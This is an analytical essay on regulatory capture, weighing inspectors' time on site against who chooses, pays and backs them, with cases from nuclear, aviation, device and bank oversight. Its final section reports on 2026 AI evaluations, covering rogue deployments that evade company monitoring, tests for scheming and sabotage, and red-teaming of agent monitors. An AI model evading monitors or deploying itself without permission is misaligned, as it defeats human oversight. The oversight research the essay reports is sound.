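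Supervision may be enough if it is good, which depends on the FAA having skilled staff and managers who support them. The panel found that the agency, like Boeing, was losing experienced people. The panel worked only a year or two after the new approval process began, so it may have judged the reforms too early.

Two sets of figures would help settle the matter. The FAA must brief Congress twice a year on how many proposed designees it rejects and why. Those briefings should show whether FAA approval is more than a formality. Boeing could also repeat its 2016 survey, which asked designees about undue pressure. The panel asked Boeing for measurements showing whether its reforms of the unit had worked, but Boeing didn't provide any.

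## Do inspectors grow lenient with time and familiarity?

The dispute over tour limits depends largely on whether inspectors go easier on a plant the longer they stay. The NRC has raised its limit from three years to ten without measuring this. Researchers have measured something close to it at medical device plants and at factories that supply clothes and toys. Others have asked nursing home inspectors and bank supervisors how much they identify with the industries they oversee.

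### Why a falling count proves little

A drop in reported faults can mean that a plant has fewer faults or that its inspector reports a smaller share of them, because the count is the number of faults multiplied by the share reported. Suppose a plant has ten faults and its resident inspector reports eight, then three years later reports four. The plant may have fixed half its faults while the inspector still reports 80 percent of those left, or all ten may remain and the inspector now reports only 40 percent.

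Experience can also hide leniency. An inspector might get better at spotting faults but less willing to report them, and the number reported would then stay flat.

Comparing inspectors who know a site with those who don't can also mislead, because agencies don't assign inspectors at random. A manager may send the same person back to a troubled plant because they already understand its problems. If something later goes wrong there, the inspector's familiarity with the plant will look like the cause.

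Departures can also make inspectors seem to grow lenient over time. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) found that tougher Australian nursing home inspectors were more likely to leave the agency than softer ones. Where this happens, veterans will be more lenient on average than newcomers even if no inspector ever changes. A fair test has to follow the same inspectors, or at least the same sites, over time.

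### Auditors who return to the same factory

Many multinational companies hire private auditors to check that their suppliers obey a code of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one of the largest auditing firms conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. They compared each factory with itself over time, so lasting differences between factories could not distort the result.

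Audit teams reported 4 percent fewer violations when at least one member had audited the factory before, or about 6.2 instead of the average 6.5. The drop was about twice as large when the factory or its agent paid for the audit. The 4 percent estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large.

The researchers also had to account for how many audits a factory had already had. On average, auditors found 2.2 fewer violations at a factory's third audit than at its first, and 2.8 fewer at its fourth, regardless of who carried out the audits. Some of that decline was presumably real improvement, and some may have been factories learning what to hide. The drop by the third audit was about seven times as large as the effect of a familiar auditor, so attributing the whole decline to leniency would have greatly overstated how lenient auditors became.

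The auditing firm told the researchers that it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader on each team. This makes it less likely that auditors who already knew a factory were reporting on better factories. Short and colleagues accept that they can't rule out hidden differences, and they call for randomised experiments.

They offer two explanations for the effect. Auditors may become too friendly with managers, or they may keep looking where they found problems last time and miss new ones elsewhere. The records can't show which is right. If the second is right, auditors can miss problems without sympathising with the factory, and a different checklist might help as much as a different auditor.

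Experience in the job had the opposite effect to experience at the site. Teams reported more violations the longer their longest-serving member had been with the firm, although each extra year added less. Each training course was associated with 0.14 more violations, so two courses would roughly cancel the effect of a familiar auditor. This fits GAO's old argument that inspectors benefit from seeing a variety of plants.

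It's hard to say how this applies to resident inspectors. The effect may be larger for them, because they see the plant's staff every day, while the auditors only visited. The study also counted a team as familiar if one member had been there before, and almost two-thirds of the audits involved two or more people, so many "familiar" teams included newcomers. But the effect may be smaller for NRC inspectors because, unlike private auditors, they don't work for a business that needs clients.

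Short and colleagues also cite work on government inspectors by Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen, who linked milder penalties to familiarity, and stricter monitoring to larger inspection teams. The result on team size somewhat supports the NRC's practice of keeping a second resident at each plant.

### Device plants and later recalls

Violation counts are an unreliable measure of an inspector's leniency because the inspector decides what to record. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) instead used product recalls that came after the inspections. They linked 4,767 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device plants to 2,863 later recalls, and tested whether the risk of a recall depended on how often the same investigator had visited the plant.

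The risk of a future recall was 21 percent higher after an investigator's second inspection of a plant than after the first, and 57 percent higher after the third, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from INFORMS, which publishes the study's journal. Ball said that inspection results strongly predicted recalls, but only on an investigator's first visit to a plant. This is the study's most worrying finding, because a clean report is of little use if it no longer distinguishes safe plants from unsafe ones.

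The 57 percent figure has a thin base. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits. It also splits the 1,570 repeat visits into two kinds, with strikingly different results:

| Type of repeat visit | Number | Risk of a later recall |
|---|---|---|
| The same investigator had also made the previous inspection | 1,147 | About 20 percent higher |
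| Another investigator had inspected the plant in between | 423 | About 40 percent lower |

The pattern fits better with the plant's staff relaxing because they know who is coming next and what that person will check. If the main problem were friendship with the plant's managers, one visit by a colleague would hardly end it. Siemsen similarly suggested that familiarity lets the plant "relax its standards". The investigator might then be perfectly honest, so this wouldn't be capture, but the public would be no safer than if it were, and sending someone new would still help.

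The 40 percent reduction is suspiciously large, though. It would mean that an investigator who returns after a gap does much better than one who is new to the plant. Perhaps knowledge of the plant is very valuable once another investigator has interrupted the routine, or perhaps the FDA used this pattern at plants that were safer for other reasons.

The researchers checked whether worse plants got the same investigator more often. Plants with more past recalls or worse inspection results did not. Plants whose devices needed the FDA's strictest form of approval did, but the main analysis controlled for the type of approval, as well as recent recalls, the number of products and differences between companies. Its result held when they looked only at routine inspections, and when they controlled for lasting differences between individual investigators.

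Another test in the appendix gives less support to the idea that investigators grow lenient. Those who knew a plant were about as likely as others to give it "official action", the worst of the three possible results. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out leniency, since the odds of that result could still fall by nearly a fifth with each visit.

Recalls are a better measure than violations, but an imperfect one, because a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on the market. Only 80 of the recalls were in the FDA's most serious class, so the study provides little evidence about disasters, which matter most at a nuclear plant.

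INFORMS reports an estimate that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel, or about $8,000 per recall prevented. But the researchers based the estimate on past records, and rotation will prevent those recalls only if familiarity caused them.

### What a newcomer doesn't know

People have also debated rotation for financial auditors. The proposals that Short and colleagues cite would replace the whole audit firm rather than the individual auditor. California has a similar rule for greenhouse gas reports, requiring companies to change verification firms every six years.

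Replacing the firm ends more relationships than replacing one person, including the business relationship between the two companies. It also loses more knowledge, because the old firm's staff leave with what they learned about where problems tend to occur. Managers at several factory-auditing firms told Short and colleagues that sending the same auditors back could make an audit quicker, because they already knew the site and its staff.

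In the factory study, that advantage did not make up for whatever familiar auditors missed or left out, since they still reported fewer violations. The FDA results suggest a compromise in which an inspector may return to a site only after someone else has inspected it. This makes the NRC's guidance on sending a resident back to the same plant for another tour look more reasonable, provided a different resident has served there in between.

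### Does sympathy change what inspectors do?

In cultural capture, an inspector is supposed to first identify with the industry and then treat it more gently. Makkai and Braithwaite found little support for the second step. In their study, a nursing home inspector could show one of three attitudes without the others: identification with the industry, sympathy with homes' problems in meeting standards, and a lack of toughness about enforcement.

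Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes, and those who hoped to get a job in it tended to identify and sympathize with it more. But none of this did much to explain how toughly inspectors enforced the rules. The researchers concluded that capture depends on the situation and is not a lasting trait of a person.

*Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) describes an inspection of a nursing home in a large US city. The inspectors found rodent droppings and staff with no training in resuscitation, and they thought the home should probably close. They had no fondness for the home, but they responded weakly because a lawyer for a nursing home had recently given them a punishing time over another case and they didn't want to go through that again. Moving them to another district wouldn't have helped, because they would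 have faced lawyers there too.

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, found more support for the theory in a survey of staff at the two Dutch financial supervisory agencies. Staff rated six statements from one to seven to measure how strongly they identified with the financial sector. One was "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". Another was about usually saying "we" when talking about the sector, which is close to the "my licensee" that NRC supervisors used to listen for.

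Supervisors who had worked in finance for longer identified with the industry more, and those who identified with it more rated their own performance lower. The link between identifying with the industry and lower ratings disappeared among people with a strong professional identity as supervisors. This suggests that an agency can protect its staff's performance by strengthening that professional identity.

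These links are weak. Years in finance account for only about 3 percent of the variation in identification. Performance was measured by how well respondents thought their boss would rate their work, not by how strict they were with banks. The survey's finding also concerns earlier jobs in the industry, whereas a tour limit is meant to deal with attachments that form during a posting.

### Southwest Airlines

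In March 2007 Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed fuselage inspections required by an FAA safety order. It told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline the next day. He allowed many of the planes to keep flying, according to PBS's *FAA Inspectors Claim Agency Was Lax on Safety Enforcement*. The Washington Times (2008) reported that dozens of aircraft had missed inspections and flown with cracks, and that some inspections were 30 months overdue.

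House investigators found that he had also blocked his own staff. FAA inspectors warned for nearly three years that Southwest didn't reliably track such orders, but their supervisor repeatedly vetoed strong enforcement, according to the trade publication AIN (2008). Inspectors at other airlines also complained that FAA managers were "too close to airline management".

The FAA knew about the problem long before the public did. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation Inspector General, the agency's internal reviews had reached findings about the supervisor as early as April 2007, a year before his staff testified at a House hearing.

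This looks like a typical case of an overseer growing too close to his host, but he may have been lenient from the start, so it doesn't show that time was to blame. The inspectors who raised the alarm worked in the same office and dealt with the same airline, and nearly three years of contact did not stop them from speaking up. Rotating every inspector would have moved them too, perhaps before they had gathered enough evidence to be believed.

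*Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (Scovel, 2008), Inspector General Calvin Scovel's testimony to the House committee, reports that his office recommended that the FAA periodically rotate its supervisory inspectors and set up an independent body to investigate safety concerns raised by its own employees. The FAA rejected both recommendations. The Inspector General considered them fundamental to better oversight and asked the FAA to reconsider.

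Defense Daily's *Public Airing of Southwest Maintenance Lapses* lists the remedies the FAA chose instead. The agency promised tougher ethical standards for inspectors and a quicker way for them to take concerns to senior officials. It also planned to require that voluntary disclosures of violations come from senior airline officials. These measures might well have helped the Southwest whistleblowers, but they left supervisors in place.

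Some of the FAA's problems came from missed inspections rather than from inspectors' closeness to the airlines. In 2005 the Inspector General found that inspectors had failed to complete 26 percent of the inspections planned under the agency's system for overseeing airlines. Half of the missed inspections were in areas the FAA had already identified as risky.

### How to separate leniency from improvement

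Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections to model how often violations occurred. He extended the models to allow for violations that inspectors missed and those that persisted from one inspection to the next. This let him study how detection rates varied and which plants were most prone to break the rules.

If an inspector reports few violations at every plant while colleagues report more at those same plants, the inspector is probably the reason, but if everyone reports few at one plant, the plant is probably good. Feinstein had to estimate missed violations with a model, so his results depend on its assumptions. Differences between inspectors also do not show whether any one of them changes during a tour.

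A more direct test would use back-checks:

1. Choose the plants at random, so that managers can't steer visits towards residents they already doubt.
2. Have a visiting inspector check the same equipment as the resident in the same week, without seeing the resident's results.
3. Have both record every fault, including minor ones.
4. Plot the difference between their counts against the resident's months at the site.

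If the plant improved, both the resident and the visitor would find fewer faults, so the improvement couldn't be mistaken for leniency. A resident who is still learning should miss more faults than the visitor at first and then catch up. If the resident later falls behind again, mostly by missing faults that would embarrass the plant, leniency becomes the most likely explanation.

This only works if trained inspectors normally agree. Braithwaite and colleagues report that agreement between raters in their Australian nursing home research ranged from 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. But such scores often measure only whether two people rank homes in the same order. Two inspectors could score 1 even if one always reported two fewer faults than the other, so a test for leniency also has to compare their totals.

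The NRC could begin at little extra cost, because each of its roughly 120 reactor residents must already spend a week a year at another site. They could use some of that week to repeat the local resident's latest inspection. If inspections found 6.5 faults on average, as the factory audits did, and varied only by chance, about 55 inspections by familiar inspectors and 55 by strangers would give a good chance of detecting a 20 percent difference. Detecting a 4 percent difference would take about 1,500 of each. A year of these visits could therefore reveal serious leniency, but not the slight leniency that Short and colleagues found.

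The agency could also learn something from its existing records by looking at what happens when one resident replaces another.

| Evidence | If the old resident had grown lenient | If the plant had improved |
|---|---|---|
| Findings late in the old resident's tour | Fall | Fall |
| Findings after the new resident arrives | Jump | Stay low |
| Faults the new resident finds | Many are old | Few are old |
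| Unplanned shutdowns | Don't fall | Fall |

The age of the faults matters because new inspectors can be overzealous. Short and colleagues cite research suggesting that new inspectors write up nearly everything because they lack the confidence to judge which violations are risky. A jump in findings after a handover might therefore show only that the newcomer is nervous. That explanation is much less plausible for a serious fault that has been visible for three years.

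### How large the effect is, and when it starts

None of these studies follows resident inspectors through their tours. Feinstein studied inspections in the same industry but asked a different question, and the other studies cover people who visit a site or supervise banks.

The best estimates for those visitors are that reported violations fall by 4 percent and the risk of a recall rises by about a fifth. The two figures measure different things, so they don't conflict. A slightly less vigilant inspector could miss a few serious faults, and the plant's staff may also relax in ways the inspector never sees.

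Both effects appear as early as the second visit. If they depend on how much contact an inspector has had with the staff, a resident would reach that amount within weeks of arriving, and whether the resident stays seven years or ten would make little difference. Regular checks by outsiders would be far more useful.

But the effect may depend on the years that pass rather than the hours of contact. The FDA study covered 2,244 plants over seven years, at roughly one inspection per plant every three years, so an investigator's third visit in a row might come six years after the first. If so, the risk of leniency could be greatest in a resident's later years at a site, and the NRC has just added three years to residents' postings.

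## Do choice, pay and backing matter more than time on site?

Tour limits are based on the idea that time on site is the main threat to an overseer's independence. Independence may instead depend more on who chooses and pays the overseer, and on whether their superiors support them when they find something unwelcome. The 737 MAX case can't show which view is right, but a randomised experiment in India offers stronger evidence.

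### Auditors chosen and paid by the plant

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent the readings to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

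The old system already included rotation, since no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off firms that filed false reports. But a firm that had to give up one plant still needed other plants to hire it, so it gained from being known as lenient.

The prices suggest that many auditors weren't taking the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000.

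The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010 the researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
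4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did.

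| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed a plant within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants that they had not chosen and that did not pay them. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

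The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in wastewater. Part of that difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. With the most extreme readings capped, the fall was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Only the worst polluters cleaned up, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used its powers. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70 percent of the time. For plants less than one and a half times over, it did so less than 10 percent of the time. An honest report seems to have changed a plant's behaviour only when the regulator was likely to act on it.

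### What the experiment can't separate

The researchers introduced the first three parts together and had too few plants to test each one alone. Auditors may have become more honest because plants no longer chose them, because plants no longer paid them, because the fee now covered the work, or because someone was checking.

Duflo and colleagues expected the parts of the reform to depend on one another. An auditor who faces back-checks but still needs the plant to rehire him has mixed incentives. Random assignment won't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the laboratory tests.

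Two results give some evidence about individual parts of the new system. The pollution that auditors reported under it fell through the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. At plants under the old system, audit firms reported more accurately if they had recently had a back-check. However, the researchers didn't randomise the timing of the bonus, and they call the second result tentative.

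Under the old system, a plant could keep the same audit firm for three years. Random assignment under the new system probably often sent auditors to plants they didn't know, so some of the gain may have come from auditors being less familiar with their plants. That part was probably small, because familiarity made little difference in the factory audits that Short and colleagues studied.

The Gujarat experiment applies most directly to overseers whom the host selects or pays, such as Boeing's designees. It is less informative about NRC residents, who have never depended on the plant for their jobs. The Gujarat auditors were also closer to selling false numbers than to sympathising with their hosts, so their case was mainly one of material capture. Paying inspectors from a central pool might do little about one who has become fond of a plant's crew.

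Duflo and colleagues suggest that assigning an auditor to a client for more than a year may be better when the auditor needs time to learn the business. They don't treat long relationships as the main danger. But they warn that they followed the reform for only two years, and that the people doing the back-checks might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

### Davis-Besse: what the residents saw

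The NRC chooses and pays its resident inspectors, so a failure at a plant they inspect needs an explanation other than who chose or paid them. The worst such failure in decades came to light in March 2002, when FirstEnergy found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel at its Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from cracked tubes that pass through the lid, and the acid had eaten through the lid's six-inch-thick steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held in the pressurised water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

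The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, though the residents knew about several symptoms:

- Unexplained leakage from the cooling system had settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, up from about 0.06, even after the company repaired a faulty valve.
- Workers cleaned boric acid off the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Before that, the coolers had seldom needed cleaning.
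- Filters on the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, kept clogging with acid and contained particles of rust.

A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had also shown one of the two residents a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid itself. The resident told GAO that he didn't remember the photographs but wouldn't have thought them significant. He assumed that FirstEnergy would deal with the lid before restarting the reactor. FirstEnergy didn't finish cleaning the lid, although it recorded that it had.

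That assumption could be a sign of capture, since the resident trusted the company to solve its own problem. But the whole NRC trusted FirstEnergy. It rated the company a good performer, so it sent fewer inspectors and asked fewer questions. A new resident would have arrived with the same favourable impression.

Lack of knowledge explains more than time on site does. *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, by Collins (2004), a senior NRC official, lists the Inspector General's finding that both residents, and possibly a visiting inspector, had reviewed the report on the lid without recognising what it meant. If the visitor did see the report, an inspector who didn't work at the plant every day missed the danger too.

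The NRC had known for decades that boric acid could corrode reactor parts, but the regional inspector who oversaw the plant's 2000 refuelling had not heard of its notices about it. The agency's leakage rules were also misleading. FirstEnergy later estimated that the leak beside the hole had released 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of what the rules allowed from unidentified sources.

The residents did report some of the symptoms. In *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, the Inspector General, Bell (2004), wrote that a resident had told his regional manager about the plant's poor condition, but other regional managers never received the information. Inspection reports had recorded the leaks for years, yet managers didn't discuss them when they reviewed the plant's performance. The residents did not pass on the report about the lid. The region was also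 short-staffed, and for much of the period it had no senior engineer assigned to Davis-Besse.

### Davis-Besse: the delayed shutdown

NRC headquarters had its own chance to stop the reactor. In 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in the same kind of tubes, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection meant shutting down, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its planned refuelling at the end of March 2002.

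NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year. FirstEnergy then offered to take precautions, such as running the reactor slightly cooler, and to shut the plant down by 16 February. The NRC accepted and dropped the order.

In December 2002 the Inspector General concluded that the decision was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also found that the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant. GAO called this a Catch-22, because the agency couldn't prove there was a leak without shutting down the reactor to look.

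The NRC's commissioners rejected almost all of this. Their chairman wrote in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003) that the agency's experts had unanimously agreed that a short delay raised no significant safety concern. The inspection later found cracks of the size and type the experts had predicted. He added that nobody at headquarters had known about the corrosion, and that it was "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision as if they had.

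Meserve is right about the hindsight, but his defence of the risk assessment is less convincing. GAO's consultants found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even the NRC's own estimate exceeded the level it generally accepts. In September 2001 the NRC's staff had concluded that the plant met only one of five safety principles. The NRC took a year to explain its decision to let the reactor keep running, and GAO found the explanation incomplete.

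According to GAO, some staff were worried about the delay, but none told management that a tube was likely to break loose before February. So NIRS, a group that opposes nuclear power, goes a little too far when it treats the case as one of managers overruling their staff.

Headquarters bears little of the blame for the hole itself, because the delay added 47 days to damage that had been building up for at least four years. The failure, which Collins called "institutional", lay mostly in what inspectors hadn't learned and managers hadn't passed on, at the plant, in the region and at headquarters.

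The delay still looks more like capture than any other part of the story, if the Inspector General was right about the company's finances. The officials who approved the delay worked at headquarters, and no tour limit applied to them. The same was true of the FAA managers who overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour.

The NRC's *Consolidated Recommendations* lists the 51 recommendations made by the agency's task force on the accident. They include better training on corrosion, minimum staffing levels for residents and a reminder to regional managers to visit their plants, but none calls for shorter tours. The agency also told inspectors to study three to six of each plant's repairs and other fixes in depth every year, in addition to the regular team inspection, which the Commission made less frequent in 2026.

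### Examiners inside the banks

Government examiners also work inside the largest American banks. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wanted to know why his staff had failed to see the financial crisis coming. He gave David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, unlimited access to find out.

Beim concluded that the New York Fed had become too deferential to the banks, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who diluted their findings in search of a consensus. One supervisor told Beim that he had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. This is only one person's remark, but if what he saw is at all typical, no practical tour limit would be short enough to prevent capture. Beim recommended hiring experts who weren't afraid to speak up, and encouraging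 them to do so.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, seemed to be that kind of expert. The New York Fed hired her in 2011, placed her at Goldman Sachs and dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. In one, her superior spent 40 minutes trying to persuade her to change her conclusion that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest.

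Another recording was made after a meeting with Goldman about a deal that her superior considered legal but "shady". In it, a colleague worried that the examiners' questions might discourage the bank from volunteering such information in future. Kwak described the same trade-off between independence and information.

Segarra sued, claiming that the New York Fed had punished her for her finding about Goldman. The New York Fed said it had fired her for poor performance. The court dismissed the case without deciding whether her claim was true. Segarra chose what to record, so the tapes may not give a fair picture of the office.

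If her account is right, a tour limit would not have helped her. She had been at Goldman for only a few months and was willing to criticise it, but she needed her superiors' support. Beim had found the same problem two years before she arrived, which makes her story more believable, though it doesn't prove why she lost her job.

Personal ties also caused trouble. American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* reports that a former Goldman employee admitted to illegally obtaining confidential documents from a friend at the New York Fed. Rotating staff wouldn't have helped in that case either.

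### GAO's reviews of the bank regulators

Members of Congress later asked GAO to examine the risk of capture at the bank regulators. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) reported that the Federal Reserve Board had not finished its system for managing risks across the agency. This limited the Board's ability to deal with capture in the programme that supervises the largest banks.

In 2019 GAO made nine recommendations to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises more than 1,300 institutions with $12 trillion in assets. The OCC disagreed with five and clearly accepted only one, according to RegReport's *Over objections by bank regulator, GAO makes nine recommendations* (2019).

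One dispute was about whether to keep early drafts of examiners' conclusions. According to American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture*, the OCC replied that keeping drafts that might not be fully informed "serves little purpose" and would make important records harder to find. The filing concern is reasonable, but without the drafts, nobody can check later whether an examiner or a manager softened a finding.

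GAO also still supports rotation. In 2024 it found that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks, rotated the examiners who led inspections of large banks but not the case managers who oversaw those banks. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that the Federal Reserve and the OCC rotated both. In a later letter quoted by Starling Insights, GAO urged the FDIC to rotate its case managers so that decisions to escalate a problem would be "independent and evidence-based".

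This is compatible with GAO's 1983 advice on nuclear residents if a case manager can take on a different bank without moving house. But GAO's bank reviews mostly examine whether an agency has the right policies. They don't measure whether examiners who rotate are stricter than those who stay.

### Two supervisors at the same bank

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) comes closer to measuring strictness. It compares the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave the same American state banks under the same rules. By law, these supervisors take turns examining many state banks, on a fixed schedule that neither they nor the banks choose.

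Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors then partly offset these downgrades by raising ratings more often. When it was the federal supervisors' turn, banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital relative to their assets, so the visits seem to have changed the banks' behaviour, or at least their accounts.

Where state supervisors were more lenient relative to the federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government assistance they had received. This suggests that the state supervisors were too lenient, not just more lenient than the federal ones, although those states may have differed in other ways too.

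State regulators objected to some of the data and complained that two of the four researchers worked for Federal Reserve banks. The fixed schedule partly addresses the complaint, because it prevented either side from picking the weaker banks. The researchers could still have chosen biased measures.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to state supervisors giving more weight to local economic conditions, and partly to differences in resources. A state official who lowers a bank's rating may worry about local businesses that need loans. They found no sign that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. In an earlier version, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) named capture by the industry as a partial explanation, but the published version doesn't include it.

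This supports the view that overseers follow the priorities of the agency that employs them. Both groups were on a government payroll, so government pay alone does not prevent such a gap. Time explains the gap poorly, since both groups kept returning to the same banks.

Alternating between state and federal supervisors may also have made the state ones more useful than their ratings suggest. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, describes a theory that the two act as "good cop/bad cop", with banks telling the friendlier state supervisors more because they fear the federal ones. SIEPR also points out that divided supervision can delay action, as it did when two federal agencies coordinated poorly over Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history.

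### Which explanation is stronger?

In Gujarat, changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors had a far larger effect than familiarity had in the studies of repeat visits. But the comparison favors the Gujarat reform because the old system was so bad. An agency whose inspectors already have secure government salaries has much less to gain from changing who pays them. For Boeing's designees, who chooses and pays them looks like the more urgent problem. For nuclear residents and bank examiners, the choice is between limiting their time with the host and making sure their managers support them.

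Davis-Besse and the New York Fed both suggest that backing matters more than time on site. In each case someone close to the host reported a problem, and their superiors did too little about it. But these are case histories of failures, and investigators may be biased towards blaming managers because an overruled finding leaves memos, draft orders and angry employees, while a resident who has slowly stopped noticing faults leaves almost no evidence.

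The two causes also affect each other. An inspector whose managers ignore difficult findings has little reason to keep making them, and may gradually adopt the host's view. This would look like an effect of time on site, although a better manager could have prevented it.

### How to find out

A larger version of the Gujarat experiment could separate choice from time. Every auditor would receive the same fee from a central pool and face the same back-checks, while researchers randomly divided the plants into four groups:

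| | New auditor every year | Same auditor for several years |
|---|---|---|
| **Plant chooses the auditor** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Regulator assigns the auditor** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Groups 1 and 3 should produce the fewest false reports if time matters most, and groups 3 and 4 should if choice does. Group 4 is the most interesting for nuclear plants because its auditors stay for years but owe the plant nothing. The experiment would need to run for more than two years, and it would need many more than 473 plants if the effect of time is as small as the factory audits suggest.

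To test whether managers support their inspectors, an agency could keep inspectors' first drafts, which the OCC didn't want to do. A reviewer would compare each draft with the final report and use back-checks to see which was closer to the truth. Time on site is the problem if long-serving inspectors write softer drafts than newcomers do about the same faults. If the two groups' drafts are equally tough but the final reports are weaker than the drafts, managers are the problem.

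The FDIC could run a third test if it starts to rotate its case managers. It could rotate them at randomly chosen banks first and see whether the new managers escalate problems their predecessors had left alone.

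## Outside evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, began letting outside researchers work inside their companies to assess the risks of their models. These embedded evaluators belong to separate organisations but can see internal systems that the public can't. No regulator sends them, and each company negotiates terms with each evaluator, including what the evaluator may look at and publish.

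### What outside testers could see before

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies what AI models can do on their own. It ran its first tests of the companies' models under non-disclosure agreements. It later had to explain that the tests were not audits, because some people had come to believe that it officially oversaw all the leading companies and would speak up if it saw anything alarming.

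Other groups ran their own tests. Apollo Research, for example, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with pre-release versions and other recent OpenAI models, according to Apollo's *Scheming research*.

METR got more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and let it read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

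METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

The companies could remove their own non-public information from the report but had no right to approve the report as a whole, though some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluations for approval. A company could also drop out silently at any point before it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part at first. METR said it offered this option partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

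A few outside evaluators had already worked inside AI companies for short periods. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities in March. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which it ran with a researcher from another group, Redwood Research.

### The September pledges

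In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for every leading AI company to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training processes were safe. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving this access without waiting for its rivals.

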